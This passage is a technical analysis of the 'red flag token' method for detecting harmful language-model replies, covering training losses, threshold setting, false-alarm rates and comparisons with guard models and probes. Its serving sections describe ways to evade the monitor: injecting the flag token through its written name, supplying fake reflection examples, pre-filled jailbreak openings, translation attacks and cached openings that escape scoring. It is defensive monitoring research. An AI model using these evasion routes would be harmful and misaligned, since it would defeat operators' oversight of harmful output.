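5. Compute the three terms, add them with their weights, and update the LoRA module.

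The developer can compute both the flag loss and the after-flag term in one run of the model, because the inserted flag can't affect the predictions that come before it. To compare the text after the flag, the developer has to align the flagged and unflagged sequences, because the flag shifts every later token by one place. The reference model doesn't need a separate copy in memory, because switching off the LoRA module restores the original model.

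The terms leave some text uncovered:

| Text | What training does there |
|---|---|
| Harmful reply before the offset *k* | Nothing directly |
| Harmful reply from *k* to *i* | Raises the flag probability |
| Harmful reply after the inserted flag | Keeps predictions close to the reference model |
| Harmless reply | Keeps predictions close to the reference model |

All of this training takes place in the assistant's turn, so the flag probability while the model reads a user's message is a by-product. An operator has less reason to trust it.

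### A worked example

Suppose that, early in training, the flag probabilities at the three positions in "Sure, here are" are 0.02, 0.10 and 0.40. Their negative logarithms are 3.91, 2.30 and 0.92, which add up to 7.13. Multiplying this sum by its weight of 3 gives 21.4. If the after-flag divergence is 0.5 and the harmless divergence is 0.3, the total loss is 21.4 + 0.5 + (8 × 0.3), or 24.3.

If the model sampled its reply at these probabilities, the chance of passing all three positions without a flag would be 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.60, or 53%. The reply would contain a flag only about 47% of the time, although the probability at the third position is already 40%. An operator who reads the probabilities has much more information than one who waits for the token to appear.

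Suppose further training raises the three probabilities to 0.60, 0.80 and 0.90, which lowers the weighted flag loss to 2.5. If the harmless divergence has also risen to 1.0, it contributes 8 after weighting, and the total loss is 11.0. Raising the probabilities again, to 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95, would lower the weighted flag loss by another 1.4, but the total would fall only if the harmless divergence rose by less than about 0.17. The flag loss dominates early in training, and later the model can improve mainly by telling harmful and harmless text apart.

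### How the terms pull against each other

The derivative of each loss term with respect to the flag's logit measures how strongly that term raises or lowers the logit. For the flag loss at one position, the derivative is *p* − 1, where *p* is the flag probability. With the loss weighted by 3, the upward push on the logit is 2.94 when *p* is 0.02, 2.70 when it is 0.10 and 1.80 when it is 0.40. The push is strongest when the model gives harmful content a low flag probability, and it fades as *p* approaches one.

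The harmless term pushes the other way. Assume that the reference model gives the flag a probability *q* of one in a million, and that ordinary tokens keep their proportions relative to each other. The weighted downward push is then

$$8\,p(1-p)\left[\log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{q}{1-q}\right].$$

| Flag probability on harmless text | Weighted loss per position | Downward push on the flag's logit |
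|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 1% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 10% | 8.45 | 8.37 |

The penalty for a stray flag probability is almost zero at 0.1% but large at 10%. These penalties also add up across the many positions in a harmless reply.

The two pushes matter most for text that the model can't classify. Suppose a harmful reply and a harmless reply, equally common in training, look identical to the model at some position. It must give both the same flag probability, and the weighted losses balance at about 3.6%, whereas a calibrated estimate of the chance of harm would be 50%. A flag probability of a few per cent can therefore indicate a substantial chance of harm, and a sensible threshold may be far below 50%.

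The direction of the KL divergence has a large effect on this figure. The formulas above measure the new model relative to the old one. If a developer swapped the two distributions, the penalty for a stray flag would fall to roughly −log(1 − *p*), and the balance would move to about 27%. Two developers who both describe their method as "a KL penalty with weight 8" could therefore need very different detection thresholds.

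The flag loss also changes the relative probabilities of ordinary words. As it raises the flag's logit, the gradient lowers every other token's logit in proportion to that token's current probability. If two candidate words have probabilities of 80% and 10%, a unit step along the gradient lowers their logits by 0.8 and 0.1, which shrinks the ratio between their probabilities from eight to about four. No term directly preserves the wording of a harmful reply before the flag appears. The after-flag term preserves similar text, but only with a flag in the context. This hardly matters when the reply really is harmful, and the third term guards against it on harmless replies.

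### Choosing the settings

#### Where to put the flag

Xhonneux and colleagues allow the index *i* to follow either a geometric or a uniform distribution. Position *j* counts towards the flag loss only when *i* is at least *j*, so the choice of distribution determines how often each position is trained on. Under a geometric distribution with a 5% chance of stopping at each position, the loss includes a position 20 tokens after the offset 36% of the time and one 100 tokens after it 0.6% of the time. Under a uniform distribution over 200 positions, it includes them 90% and 50% of the time.

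A geometric draw suits operators who want to interrupt harmful replies early. It also leaves more text after the flag for the after-flag term to cover. A uniform draw trains the model to flag harm deep inside a reply, which should help when an attacker has pre-filled a long harmful opening or when the harm comes late. Because the flag loss is a sum, longer ranges also contribute more to the total. Replacing the sum with an average removes this effect and weakens the flag loss relative to the other terms.

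The minimum offset was 16 tokens for Llama and Mistral and 0 for Phi. Another version of the paper lists 0 for Llama, with all other training settings unchanged, so anyone reproducing the Llama results should try both. An offset of 0 rewards the model for flagging before it has written anything. This allows the earliest possible warning, but the model may learn to judge the prompt alone.

With an offset of 16, the model has seen about a dozen words of the reply by the first position where training rewards a flag, which is usually enough to show whether it is complying or refusing. However, a very short harmful answer may end before that position. The offset also doesn't fully remove the shortcut, because the model can still see the prompt at every later position.

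Hiding the earlier context in half of the cases addresses this more directly, because the model then has to learn to recognise harm from the nearby text. This might also help in long conversations, where the harmful request may be thousands of tokens away. The hyperparameter table calls this setting "attention dropout", which in most software libraries means zeroing individual attention weights at random. Setting a library's option of that name to 0.5 could therefore result in a different experiment.

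#### How far to change the weights

The LoRA modules have rank 128, so their two narrow matrices are 128 wide. For a 4,000 by 4,000 weight matrix, this gives about a million trainable weights, or 6.4% of the original. A high rank lets the module change more of how the model represents harmful text, which may be necessary if the reserved token's own vector stays fixed. A lower rank would limit accidental changes and save memory. LoRA's scaling constant is 64. The standard formulation divides this constant by the rank, which halves the module's contribution.

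| Setting | Llama 3.2 3B | Mistral v3 | Phi-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.00002 |
| Minimum offset (February) | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| Batch size | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| LoRA rank | 128 | 128 | 128 |
| Cut-off on the flag loss | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The learning rate controls the size of each update. Phi's learning rate is a fifth of the other two models', so its updates are smaller and its training is slower. After a short warm-up, each model's learning rate stays constant.

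The cut-off of 0.15 probably stops the flag loss from affecting the weights once the loss falls below that value. At a single position, a loss of 0.15 corresponds to a flag probability of 86%. Raising the probability to 99% would keep changing the weights but barely improve detection, since any reasonable threshold would already have caught the reply. With the cut-off, the two KL terms guide training once the model has learned to flag an example.

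Xhonneux and colleagues did every training run on a single GPU and say they lacked the resources to tune the method properly. They think a decent balance isn't hard to find, but that better tuning would probably improve the results considerably. The weights of 3, 1 and 8 used for all three models therefore look workable rather than optimal for each one. Comparisons between the models are also uncertain, because a weaker result for one of them might be due to its settings.

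### Utility after training

Xhonneux and colleagues tested all three models on MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and on ARC. For language models like these, ARC normally means a set of school science questions, though a set of visual puzzles has the same name. They conclude that the method largely preserves utility, and by the October version they call its impact "minimal".

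Tests like these only partly test the claim. Software usually scores a multiple-choice question by comparing the probabilities of the possible answers. If the model wrongly gave the flag 30% of the probability at the position of the answer letter, the probabilities of all four letters would fall by the same proportion and the model's choice wouldn't change. A model could therefore keep its MMLU score while flagging many harmless questions. The scores do show whether training has damaged the model's knowledge, but the false positive rate is needed to measure how often the model flags harmless content.

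Open-ended replies give a better view of the text that users receive. Xhonneux and colleagues wrote a check for these in which another language model (GPT-4o in one version of the paper) reads a prompt and the beginning of a response, then answers yes or no to whether it is the start of a reasonable answer. This would catch replies that had become garbled or turned into refusals, but not a reply that opens correctly and then gives a worse explanation than the original model would have written.

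They also checked whether the safety module interferes with later training on a harmless task. They trained Llama 3.2 3B for one pass on GSM8K, a set of primary-school mathematics problems, and then attached the module:

| Model | GSM8K score |
|---|---|
| Original | 24.1% |
| After mathematics training | 61.0% |
| With one safety module added | 62.2% |
| With the red flag module applied twice | 59.4% |

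Almost all of the gain remained. The scoring accepts only answers in a prescribed format, so part of the rise from 24.1% may come from learning the format instead of the mathematics. The paper gives a margin of ±0.1 percentage points for every score, but with GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, the standard error at a score near 60% is about 1.3 points. The increase of 1.2 points with one module and the decrease of 1.6 with two are both about that size, so neither is clear evidence of benefit or harm.

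### Whether a flag disturbs the model less than a refusal

Xhonneux and colleagues argue that refusal training reduces performance on useful tasks because it requires a large change in the model's output. Inserting a single token without changing the surrounding words should reduce performance less.

Flag training, though, can change the model more than refusal training does, as measured by KL divergence on a harmful prompt. Suppose a jailbreak prompt has reduced the original model's chance of refusing to 1%, and refusal training raises it to 99%. If the model still completes each kind of reply as before, the divergence is about 4.5. Suppose instead that flag training raises the flag's probability at one position from one in a million to 86%. The divergence at that position is about 11.5, because the original model almost never used the token.

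The argument works better for the text that remains after software removes the flag. Refusal training changes the reply the user receives, while flag training would leave it much the same if the after-flag term works as intended. The reply to a harmful prompt would therefore still be harmful. The claim takes this narrower form in the October abstract, which refers to a marginal change in the generated distribution "of natural language".

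Most users care about the effect on harmless prompts, where the comparison is less favourable to the token. The penalty that protects harmless replies has the largest weight in the objective, but it does not involve flags and could be added to refusal training too. If a flag-trained model outperforms one given ordinary refusal training, the advantage might therefore come from the penalty. An experiment could isolate the token's contribution by training one copy of a model to flag and another to refuse, with the same data, LoRA rank and harmless penalty, and comparing their utility at equal levels of safety.

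*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* offers some indirect support for flag training. It compares a model's hidden state at the last token of the user's instruction with the state at the end of the whole prompt, after the special tokens that close the user's turn, and identifies harmfulness as a dimension separate from refusal. If a model already represents harmfulness separately, flag training may only have to connect that signal to a new token, without changing whether the model complies or refuses. However, a linear probe could read the same signal.

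There is also some evidence that using an unfamiliar token can lower a model's performance. Jeung and colleagues' diffusion model scored lower on MMLU when they used a token it had never seen in training. Their token replaced words throughout a reply, which is much harder for a model than inserting a single flag. But a single flag doesn't guarantee a small effect, because the effect depends on how strongly the penalties limit other changes to the model.

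### What the later versions changed

A version of the work appeared at BuildingTrust, a workshop at the ICLR 2025 machine learning conference. Over the revisions of July and October 2025, Xhonneux and colleagues shifted the emphasis from detection to what a model can do with the token after learning it. In the October abstract, they emphasise in-context learning, in which a model learns a behaviour from examples in its prompt without changes to its weights. Given suitable examples, the model can start to reason about its reply after emitting a flag, then turn away from harmful content or correct a false alarm.

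The February objective was designed to suppress this role for the flag, so the reflection has to come from the examples in the prompt. Without them, a model trained on that objective should continue its response after the flag without reflecting. An operator can therefore use the flag as either a silent marker or a prompt for reflection without training a second model, but the reliability of the reflection depends on how reliably the model responds to a few examples.

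By October, Xhonneux and colleagues also report that the flag generalises to languages that the model doesn't formally support, such as Japanese for Llama 3. HarmBench and Alpaca are in English, so if the model emits the flag for harmful content in Japanese, it has probably learned something more general than a list of English words. This eases the concern about narrow training data. It doesn't show whether the model has learned to recognise harmful replies or only dangerous subjects, because both would carry over across languages.

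*Beyond Safe Data*, a 2026 paper, tries to teach self-monitoring earlier, during pretraining. It inserts short reflections on safety at regular intervals in the training text, so that the model learns to assess what came before as part of ordinary next-token prediction. In models with 1.7 billion parameters, this improved safety classification and substantially reduced the success of attacks, including attacks through fine-tuning. The method requires control over pretraining, which few developers have, whereas Xhonneux and colleagues could add their flag to a finished model on one GPU.

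## Setting the threshold and acting on a flag

An operator can wait until the sampler, the software that picks each next token, picks the red flag token, or monitor the flag's probability at every position and act whenever it exceeds a threshold, regardless of which token the sampler picks. In the February and July 2025 versions of their paper, Xhonneux and colleagues chose monitoring because it worked well and was simpler to apply. They set the threshold at 0.001 for Llama and Phi and at 0.01 for Mistral.

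### Why such a low threshold can work

The training penalty on stray flags keeps the flag probability low even for suspicious text, so a probability of 0.001 doesn't mean a 0.1% chance of harm. If the model originally gave the reserved token a probability of one in a million, 0.001 is a thousandfold increase.

The balance between the upward and downward pushes on the flag's logit allows a rough conversion. If a share *r* of the training replies that look identical to the model at some position are harmful, and the original flag probability is *q*, the loss weights of 3 and 8 give

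$$\frac{r}{1-r} = \frac{8}{3}\,p\left[\log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{q}{1-q}\right].$$

With *q* at one in a million, a flag probability of 0.001 corresponds to about a 2% chance of harm, and 0.01 to about 20%. Real models will differ from these figures because the calculation ignores the cut-off on the flag loss and assumes training has fully converged. But it suggests that the Llama threshold is reached at a low chance of harm, while the Mistral threshold requires a considerably higher one.

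An operator can add a constant, called the logit bias, to the flag's logit. A probability of 0.001 has log-odds of −6.9, so a bias of +6.9 raises it to one half. For Mistral's threshold of 0.01, the equivalent bias is +4.6. Checking whether the original probability exceeds 0.001 is therefore equivalent to adding 6.9 to the logit and checking whether the new probability exceeds one half.

The two methods differ once the sampler uses the biased probabilities. For example, a harmful reply of 300 tokens might have a flag probability just above 0.001 at every position, while a harmless reply of the same length has a probability of one in a million.

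| Method | Chance of flagging the harmful reply | Chance of flagging the harmless reply |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the flag, no bias | 26% | 0.03% |
| Wait for the flag, bias of +6.9 | Almost 100% | 26% |
| Monitor with a threshold of 0.001 | 100% | 0% |

Without a bias, the flag has a 0.999 chance of not being sampled at each position of the harmful reply, so the chance that it never appears in 300 tokens is 0.999^300, or about 0.74. Adding the bias makes the flag likely to appear in the harmful reply, but it also raises the flag's probability in a harmless reply to about 0.001 per position, which gives a harmless reply of the same length about a 26% chance of a false alarm. Monitoring avoids both problems because it doesn't depend on whether the flag is sampled.

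Common sampling settings make waiting for the flag even less reliable. Top-p sampling with a value of 0.9 keeps only the most likely tokens that together account for 90% of the probability, which almost always excludes a flag with a probability of 0.001. Temperature, which divides every logit before the softmax, also changes the flag probability. If one ordinary word holds nearly all the remaining probability, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.9 cuts a flag probability of 0.001 to about 0.0005. The operator should therefore read the flag probability before applying either setting, so that users who change the settings don't also change how easily the threshold is reached.

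### A token that never enters the text

If the operator only monitors the flag probability, the token is never added to the text, and the detector works like a classifier head on a fine-tuned model. Detectors that read a model's internal states, such as the one in *LLM Safety From Within* (2026), can also monitor a reply as the model generates it.

Monitoring also leaves part of the training unused. In half of the after-flag training cases, Xhonneux and colleagues hid the prompt and everything written before the flag, so that the flag's representation would have to carry information about the harmful reply. Later tokens can use that information only if the flag is in the text. An operator who only wants to monitor can record the flag's probability and then block the sampler from choosing the flag.

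### False alarms in longer replies

A monitor that checks every token has many chances to make a mistake. If 0.05% of harmless positions exceed the threshold and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a 200-token reply is

$$1 - 0.9995^{200} \approx 9.5\%.$$

For 2,000 tokens, it is about 63%. A detector that looks nearly perfect per token could therefore interrupt most long answers.

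The errors are unlikely to be independent, because neighbouring positions share almost all of their context. If a description of rat poison pushes the flag probability over the threshold at one word, it will probably stay there for the next few words. In 1,000 harmless replies of 200 tokens each, a per-token rate of 0.05% produces 100 false alarms. These affect about 95 replies if they are scattered at random, but only five if they occur in runs of 20, with one run per reply. The operator therefore can't work out from the per-token rate alone how many users will see a false alarm.

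One remedy is to act only when at least two positions exceed the threshold. If errors were independent across positions, this would cut the false alarm rate for a 200-token reply from 9.5% to about 0.5%. It would do little about errors that come in runs of 20 tokens, and it might miss a harmful passage that raises the flag probability only briefly. Averaging the score over a window of tokens has similar drawbacks and also delays the alarm.

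Setting the threshold from whole replies is more reliable. The operator collects harmless replies of realistic length, records the highest flag probability in each and chooses a threshold that only an acceptable share of these maximums exceed. With 10,000 replies and a target false positive rate of 0.1%, the operator sets the threshold just below the tenth-highest maximum. This method accounts for clustering without assuming independence. The operator then measures the true positive rate at that threshold on a separate set of harmful replies.

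Xhonneux and colleagues measured false positives on 159 harmless prompts. They took 119 from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, and 40 from a set written to resemble the phrasing of HarmBench's harmful requests. The second group can expose a detector that reacts to wording alone. But with 159 prompts, a single false alarm amounts to 0.6%, and a run with none would still be compatible with a true rate of almost 2%. An operator can't use a set this small to confirm a rate of one in a thousand.

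Refusals need a separate check. Xhonneux and colleagues found that rewarding the flag from the first position also raised its probability when the model refused. It hardly matters if a flag stops a refusal, since the operator can replace it with another one. In a log, however, the flagged refusals would look like harmful replies even though the model had behaved correctly.

### Long conversations

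Each training conversation has only one user message and one reply, with the flag usually near the start. To test whether detection still worked later in a conversation, Xhonneux and colleagues appended harmful requests from the HarmBench test set to harmless chats from UltraChat. The July version uses 50 chats and 50 harmful prompts, with conversations of up to about 2,000 tokens.

In one example, the user asks about a picket line at the State Bar of California and then about a state law on climate spending. The next message asks how to build a bomb, and the reply begins with a pre-filled agreement. The flag probability stays low during the two harmless replies, then rises sharply over the pre-filled text and the instructions that follow. Across the test, Xhonneux and colleagues found that detection did not decline as conversations grew longer.

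The results suggest that the model hasn't simply learned to put a flag near the start of a chat. They are less informative about gradual attacks, in which an attacker might start with general chemistry and ask for slightly more dangerous details in each message, because the harmful request in the tests is abrupt and open and follows an unrelated conversation. Many models also now accept far more than 2,000 tokens, so a long document or a day's work with a coding assistant would go well beyond the tested range.

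Fifty chats are also too few to estimate the false alarm rate precisely. Even if none of them had caused a false alarm, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 6% per chat. A single position above the threshold triggers an alarm, so the highest flag probability in each harmless chat is more informative here than the typical one.

### When harm is rare

Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and the detector has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. By Bayes' rule, the share of flags that are correct is

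$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.95}{0.001 \times 0.95 + 0.999 \times 0.01} \approx 8.7\%.$$

More than nine in ten of the flags a reviewer would see are therefore false alarms. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, like the one in the February version, about 99% of the same detector's flags would be correct.

Raising the threshold can increase this share considerably, but more harmful requests then go undetected. The outcomes below assume hypothetical rates and 100,000 requests, 100 of them harmful.

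| True positive rate | False positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| 80% | 0.1% | 80 | 100 | 44% |
| 60% | 0.01% | 60 | 10 | 86% |

An operator can't choose among these rows without deciding what will happen after a flag.

### What to do with a flag

Stopping the reply gives the most immediate protection, but it is also the most disruptive response to a false alarm. In the first row of the table, the operator would interrupt about ten harmless conversations for every harmful one. This trade-off is reasonable only if a harmful reply does more than ten times as much damage as a wrongful interruption, which may be true for instructions on nerve gas but probably isn't for insults.

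Timing also limits the protection. The flag probability at a position is available before the software picks the token there, so the software can stop without releasing that token, but it can't take back text the user has already seen. Holding back the latest 20 tokens would give the detector more time to flag harmful text before the user sees it and, at 50 tokens per second, would delay the reply by only 0.4 seconds. If the operator wants a fresh answer after withdrawing text, a model trained to use [RESET] is better suited.

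Logging the flag without interrupting the conversation protects nobody at that moment, but it lets the operator test a threshold on real traffic before using it to stop replies. Logging can also reveal repeated misuse by one account, though the operator has to allow for how much each person uses the service. At a false positive rate of 1% with independent errors, an innocent user with 100 conversations has a 63% chance of at least one flag. A toxicologist's chance would be higher, because the same subject could repeatedly cause false alarms.

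Human review can correct many of these mistakes, but it takes time and exposes private conversations to another reader. Reviewing the 1,094 flags in the first row of the table would take about 36 hours at two minutes each. Reviewers usually can't act before the user has read the reply, so they are better placed to decide whether to suspend an account than to prevent a single answer. An operator can reduce the reviewers' workload by sending flagged replies to a second classifier first.

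These responses can have different thresholds. The operator could log every reply that exceeds 0.001 and stop only those that exceed 0.1, without retraining the model. A red flag token is convenient for this, though any detector that returns a graded score would work. Xhonneux and colleagues warn that operators could also use such filters for censorship, and that the filters may reinforce an operator's biases. This kind of misuse would be easier to spot if operators published the categories that lead to a stopped reply and let users appeal.

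### Letting the model reconsider

An operator can also let the model examine its own reply after a flag, guided by examples in its prompt, as Xhonneux and colleagues did in the October 2025 version.

For example, a user writing a thriller might ask for a scene in which a character makes a bomb. If the scene begins to include usable quantities, the model could flag it, note that the instructions would work outside the story, and shift to the character's fear of being caught. If the word "detonator" triggered the flag in an otherwise vague scene, the model could conclude that there was no problem and finish the scene as planned.

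Here the flag has to appear in the text so that the model can respond to it. An operator who waits for the sampler to choose the flag would miss most replies with a low flag probability. Inserting the flag automatically when its probability exceeds the threshold would combine monitoring with reflection. The examples can overcome the after-flag penalty partly because training applied that penalty to conversations without such examples.

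Reflection could be especially valuable when harm is rare. Suppose the model correctly confirms 90% of the true flags in the first row of the table and correctly dismisses 90% of the false ones. This would leave about 86 correct flags and 100 false ones, so the share of correct flags would rise from 9% to 46%. The overall true positive rate would fall from 95% to about 86%. A low threshold is therefore much more practical if a false alarm adds a few sentences of hidden reasoning than if it discards the whole reply.

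Those rates assume that the model judges flagged replies as well as it judges others, which may be too optimistic. The harmless replies it flags are the ones it has already misjudged. In a jailbreak, the prompt that led the model to begin a harmful reply is still in its context while it reflects, and may lead it to dismiss a correct flag. A developer needs to measure both how often reflection stops a harmful reply and how often it lets a wrongly flagged one continue, because a defence success rate alone would not show the second figure.

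It is also unclear how much the token itself contributes. Phan and colleagues' self-correction method also cut attack success, from 44.4% to 3.8% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 89.7% to 5.6% on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which lacks the chat model's additional training. A useful comparison would give two models the same examples, then let one reflect at regular intervals and the other only after a flag. If both were equally safe, the flag would still save time by limiting reflection to suspicious replies.

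### Flags in other languages

In the October version, Xhonneux and colleagues tested the flag in Spanish as well as Japanese, and report that the model generalises to both. Japanese is the harder test because it shares neither an alphabet nor much vocabulary with English. Such transfer would be useful because attackers can translate a request into a language where the model's safety training is weaker. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) confirm in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* that language models become less safe outside English. They also criticise the usual jailbreak success rate because it combines several influences on safety into one number, which hides the cause of a failure. The defence success rate has a similar problem, because a high score in Japanese could come from the flag or from ordinary refusals.

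A threshold set on English text may not work in another language, even if the flag still separates harmful from harmless text there. Suppose a harmful reply has a flag probability of 0.005 in English, and the same reply in Japanese has log-odds lower by 2, which makes its probability about 0.0007. If harmless Japanese replies all stay below 0.0001, the flag probability still separates the two perfectly, but a threshold of 0.001 would miss the harmful reply. An operator therefore needs harmless and harmful samples from each major language, and may need a separate threshold for each.

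### Serving the model

All of this depends on the software between the model and the user, which has to keep the flag out of both the replies users see and the messages they send. Removing it from replies is simple. Keeping it out of messages takes more care, because every special token has a written name, and some software converts that name into the real token when a user types it. The provider should process user messages as ordinary text so that this doesn't happen. Otherwise, a user could insert a flag before the harmful part of a reply, which might lower the probability of another flag because training discourages repeated ones. With in-context reflection, the user could also supply fake examples in which the model dismisses every flag as a false alarm.

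If users can pre-fill replies, the software has to score the pre-filled text as well. For a 20-token opening, it has to read the flag probability before each token and again after the last one. The model already computes hidden states for the whole opening, but serving software often calculates token probabilities only for the final position, because ordinary generation needs nothing else. Many providers also store the results for text they have seen before to avoid reprocessing it. They would have to store the flag scores too, or a harmful opening could escape the check when someone reused it.

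## Comparing accuracy and cost with guard models and classifier heads

Nobody has yet shown whether a red flag token detects harm better than a separate classifier. The February 2025 version of the red flag paper does not directly compare the token with a guard model, and the July version does not directly compare it with a guard model or a classifier head. In the July version, Xhonneux and colleagues compared their models with the same models before flag training, models trained with CAT, an adversarial training method, and models trained to put the flag only at the start of a reply.

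The original models and the CAT models have no detector, so comparisons with them measure how often attacks fail, not how well the flag separates harmful from harmless text. The fixed-position flag is a detector, but Xhonneux and colleagues changed its training as well as its position. They trained it with cross-entropy on the harmful replies and the harmless answers, whereas their own method uses KL penalties to keep the surrounding text the same. If the fixed flag does worse, either change could be the reason.

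The July experiments use classifiers only to evaluate responses. HarmBench's official classifier, a fine-tuned Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters, identified when repeated sampling had produced a harmful answer, and GPT-4o identified refusals. Xhonneux and colleagues point out that a second model needs extra computing resources, while their flag adds no computation once the model is in use. This is a reasonable argument about cost, but it doesn't address accuracy, for which the best evidence comes from experiments with other detectors.

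### What a fair test would hold constant

A developer could build four detectors from Llama 3.2 3B, using the same labelled replies for each:

- a red flag token, learned through a LoRA module
- a tuned head, which is a linear classifier on the final hidden state, trained together with a LoRA module of the same size and the same penalty on harmless text
- a plain probe, which is the same linear classifier on the original weights
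- a guard copy, which is a second copy of the model that reads the conversation and writes a verdict word

| Comparison | What a difference in accuracy would show |
|---|---|
| Red flag token and tuned head | Whether it helps to express the verdict as a token |
| Tuned head and plain probe | How much the fine-tuning contributes |
| Red flag token and guard copy | Whether one model can answer and detect as well as two |

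The labels should come from people or from a classifier that isn't being compared. If HarmBench's classifier both labelled the replies and was tested on them, it would get a perfect score by definition.

All four detectors above are discriminative as Ng and Jordan define the term, so their results on sample size can't replace this experiment. Neither can the 2025 study by Kasa and colleagues, which revisited the question with transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models.

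#### The same false positive rate

Many guard comparisons rank detectors by F1, the score that Jain and colleagues used for refusals. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, partnered with NVIDIA to compare guard models and used average F1 over three open datasets as the headline measure. F1 can hide the difference that matters most to an operator, because detectors with the same score can differ in how much harmful content they miss and how much harmless content they flag.

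Two detectors with the same F1 score can raise very different numbers of false alarms when harmful requests are rare. On a test set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless items, a hypothetical detector that catches 900 harmful items and raises 100 false alarms has an F1 of 0.90, and so does one that catches 820 and raises two. In 100,000 real requests of which 100 are harmful, the first would raise about 9,990 false alarms and the second about 200. Artificial Analysis also reports recall and specificity, the share of safe content that a detector allows. Specificity would be 90% for the first detector and 99.8% for the second.

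A fairer method is to compare true positive rates at the same false positive rate. This means resetting the red flag token's threshold for the test, because the thresholds that Xhonneux and colleagues chose for Llama, Mistral and Phi don't correspond to a common false positive rate.

#### The same view of the text

A detector that checks every token has many chances to raise a false alarm, while a guard that reads the finished reply has one. *NExT-Guard* (2026), a paper on streaming detectors, which follow a reply as it appears, counts an item as unsafe if the detector triggers at any point. This matches real use, where a single trigger is enough to interrupt the user. But the released detectors in the paper's comparison run with their default settings, so a difference between two of them may come from one developer having chosen a stricter threshold.

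The rule also ignores timing. A detector that triggers on the fifth token of a dangerous recipe gets the same credit as one that triggers on the last, although only the early trigger could have kept the recipe from the user. A fair test should record how much harmful text appeared before the flag.

An early flag may also be based on the prompt alone, so the test set needs matched pairs like those that revealed this shortcut in the guard from Lenin and colleagues.

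### Guards that write a verdict and guards that score every token

Meta released Llama Guard, a language model fine-tuned to label both prompts and responses, in December 2023. Later guards have kept the basic design and added more detailed labels. A recent example is the 8-billion-parameter version of Generative Qwen3Guard, which *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety evaluation of Arabic language models, uses as one of its judges. *SalamahBench* uses pattern matching to extract a safety label, a category of harm and, for responses, a label for whether the model refused from the guard's text.

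The refusal label would help with flagged refusals, which look like harmful replies in a log of red flags. A guard model's separate labels can show that the topic was dangerous and that the language model declined. A developer could train several red flag tokens to make similar distinctions, but each would need its own examples and threshold.

Qwen3Guard allows a nearly matched comparison, because the Qwen Team offers both a generative and a streaming version in sizes of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a setup in which software sends the user's prompt to the chatbot and the streaming guard at the same time. The guard labels the prompt, and the software decides whether to interrupt the conversation. If the conversation continues, the software sends each token of the reply to the guard as soon as the chatbot produces it.

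Comparing the two forms at the same size removes differences in scale, but they still differ in whether they use a classifier head and in how much text they classify. The generative form classifies the whole reply, while the streaming form has to classify partial text. If the streaming form has a lower F1, the cause may be the missing text rather than the head. A researcher could separate these effects by using only the streaming guard's verdict on the last token, when it also has the whole reply.

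Lenin and colleagues' HaloGuard 1.0 wrote a label, but they gave version 2.0 a linear head on a model from the Qwen3.5 family with 0.8 billion parameters. They removed the parts of the model that predict words and process images. The new head has two rows of 1,024 weights, one for each verdict, so it needs 2,048 multiplications per token. Scoring a vocabulary of 100,000 words from a hidden state of the same length would take about 102 million. Dropping the vocabulary reduces computation for a separate guard, but it wouldn't help the answering model, which has to score every word to write and so produces the flag's probability without extra computation.

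A guard model can generate a verdict quickly if the verdict is short. A guard that writes a ten-token label after every token of a 300-token reply takes 3,000 generation steps. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), from the Korean telecommunications company KT, use a classifier that outputs a single token and train it on partial replies. A one-token verdict reduces the total to 300 steps, and the guard can produce each verdict in the same step that it reads the newest token. Generating a verdict then takes almost the same compute as using a classifier head, apart from the vocabulary calculation.

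Lee and colleagues also found a way to move a guard's ability between models. They subtract the weights of an ordinary pretrained model from those of a guard with the same architecture and add the difference to a third model:

$$\theta_{\text{new guard}} = \theta_{\text{target}} + (\theta_{\text{guard}} - \theta_{\text{pretrained}}).$$

They report that this step alone improved classification over established guard models on standard safety tests. It also extended the guard to Chinese, Japanese and Korean without additional training or labels in those languages. A LoRA module is also a difference in weights, so the result gives some reason to expect that a flag module could work on a related model for another language. However, these guards only have to classify, while a model with a flag module must also keep answering users well. The transfer could make its answers worse even if its flagging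 were unaffected.

### Monitors that reuse the answering model

The most useful controlled evidence comes from *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a study at Anthropic by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues. It compared separate guard models of several sizes with detectors that save computation by reusing the answering model's calculations. The researchers trained all of them on the same set of about 70,000 synthetic prompts. Half were attempts to obtain information about building biological weapons, and the rest were harmless. Some prompts were in other languages or in cipher, and others used jailbreak templates or pre-filled replies.

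Cunningham and colleagues compared linear probes and a partly retrained version of the answering model with four separate guard models. The answering model was the largest in a family related to Claude 3 Sonnet. The guards were smaller models from the same family and cost about 25%, 9%, 2% and 0.6% as much to run.

#### How they pooled the scores

A probe produces a score at each token, and there are several ways to turn these into one verdict on a prompt. The mean probe averages the hidden states across the whole prompt before applying its weights. The moving-average probe is trained in the same way, but in use it scores each token separately and smooths the scores:

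$$E_t = 0.5\,s_t + 0.5\,E_{t-1}.$$

Here $s_t$ is the probe's score at token *t*, and the highest value of $E_t$ becomes the score for the prompt.

The difference is large when the harmful part is short. Suppose 20 consecutive tokens in a 1,000-token prompt are dangerous, and the probe's raw score is 4 on those tokens and −4 on the others. Averaging the hidden states gives a raw score of −3.84, which the sigmoid turns into about 0.02, so the prompt looks harmless. The moving average rises to 0.50 after one dangerous token and about 0.95 after five. One stray token can't push it much above 0.50, which gives some protection against isolated errors. An operator could smooth a red flag token's log-odds in the same way, without retraining.

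For the suffix probe, Cunningham and colleagues end the prompt by asking whether it contains harmful biological information, then read the hidden state at the last token. This question helps concentrate the relevant evidence in that hidden state.

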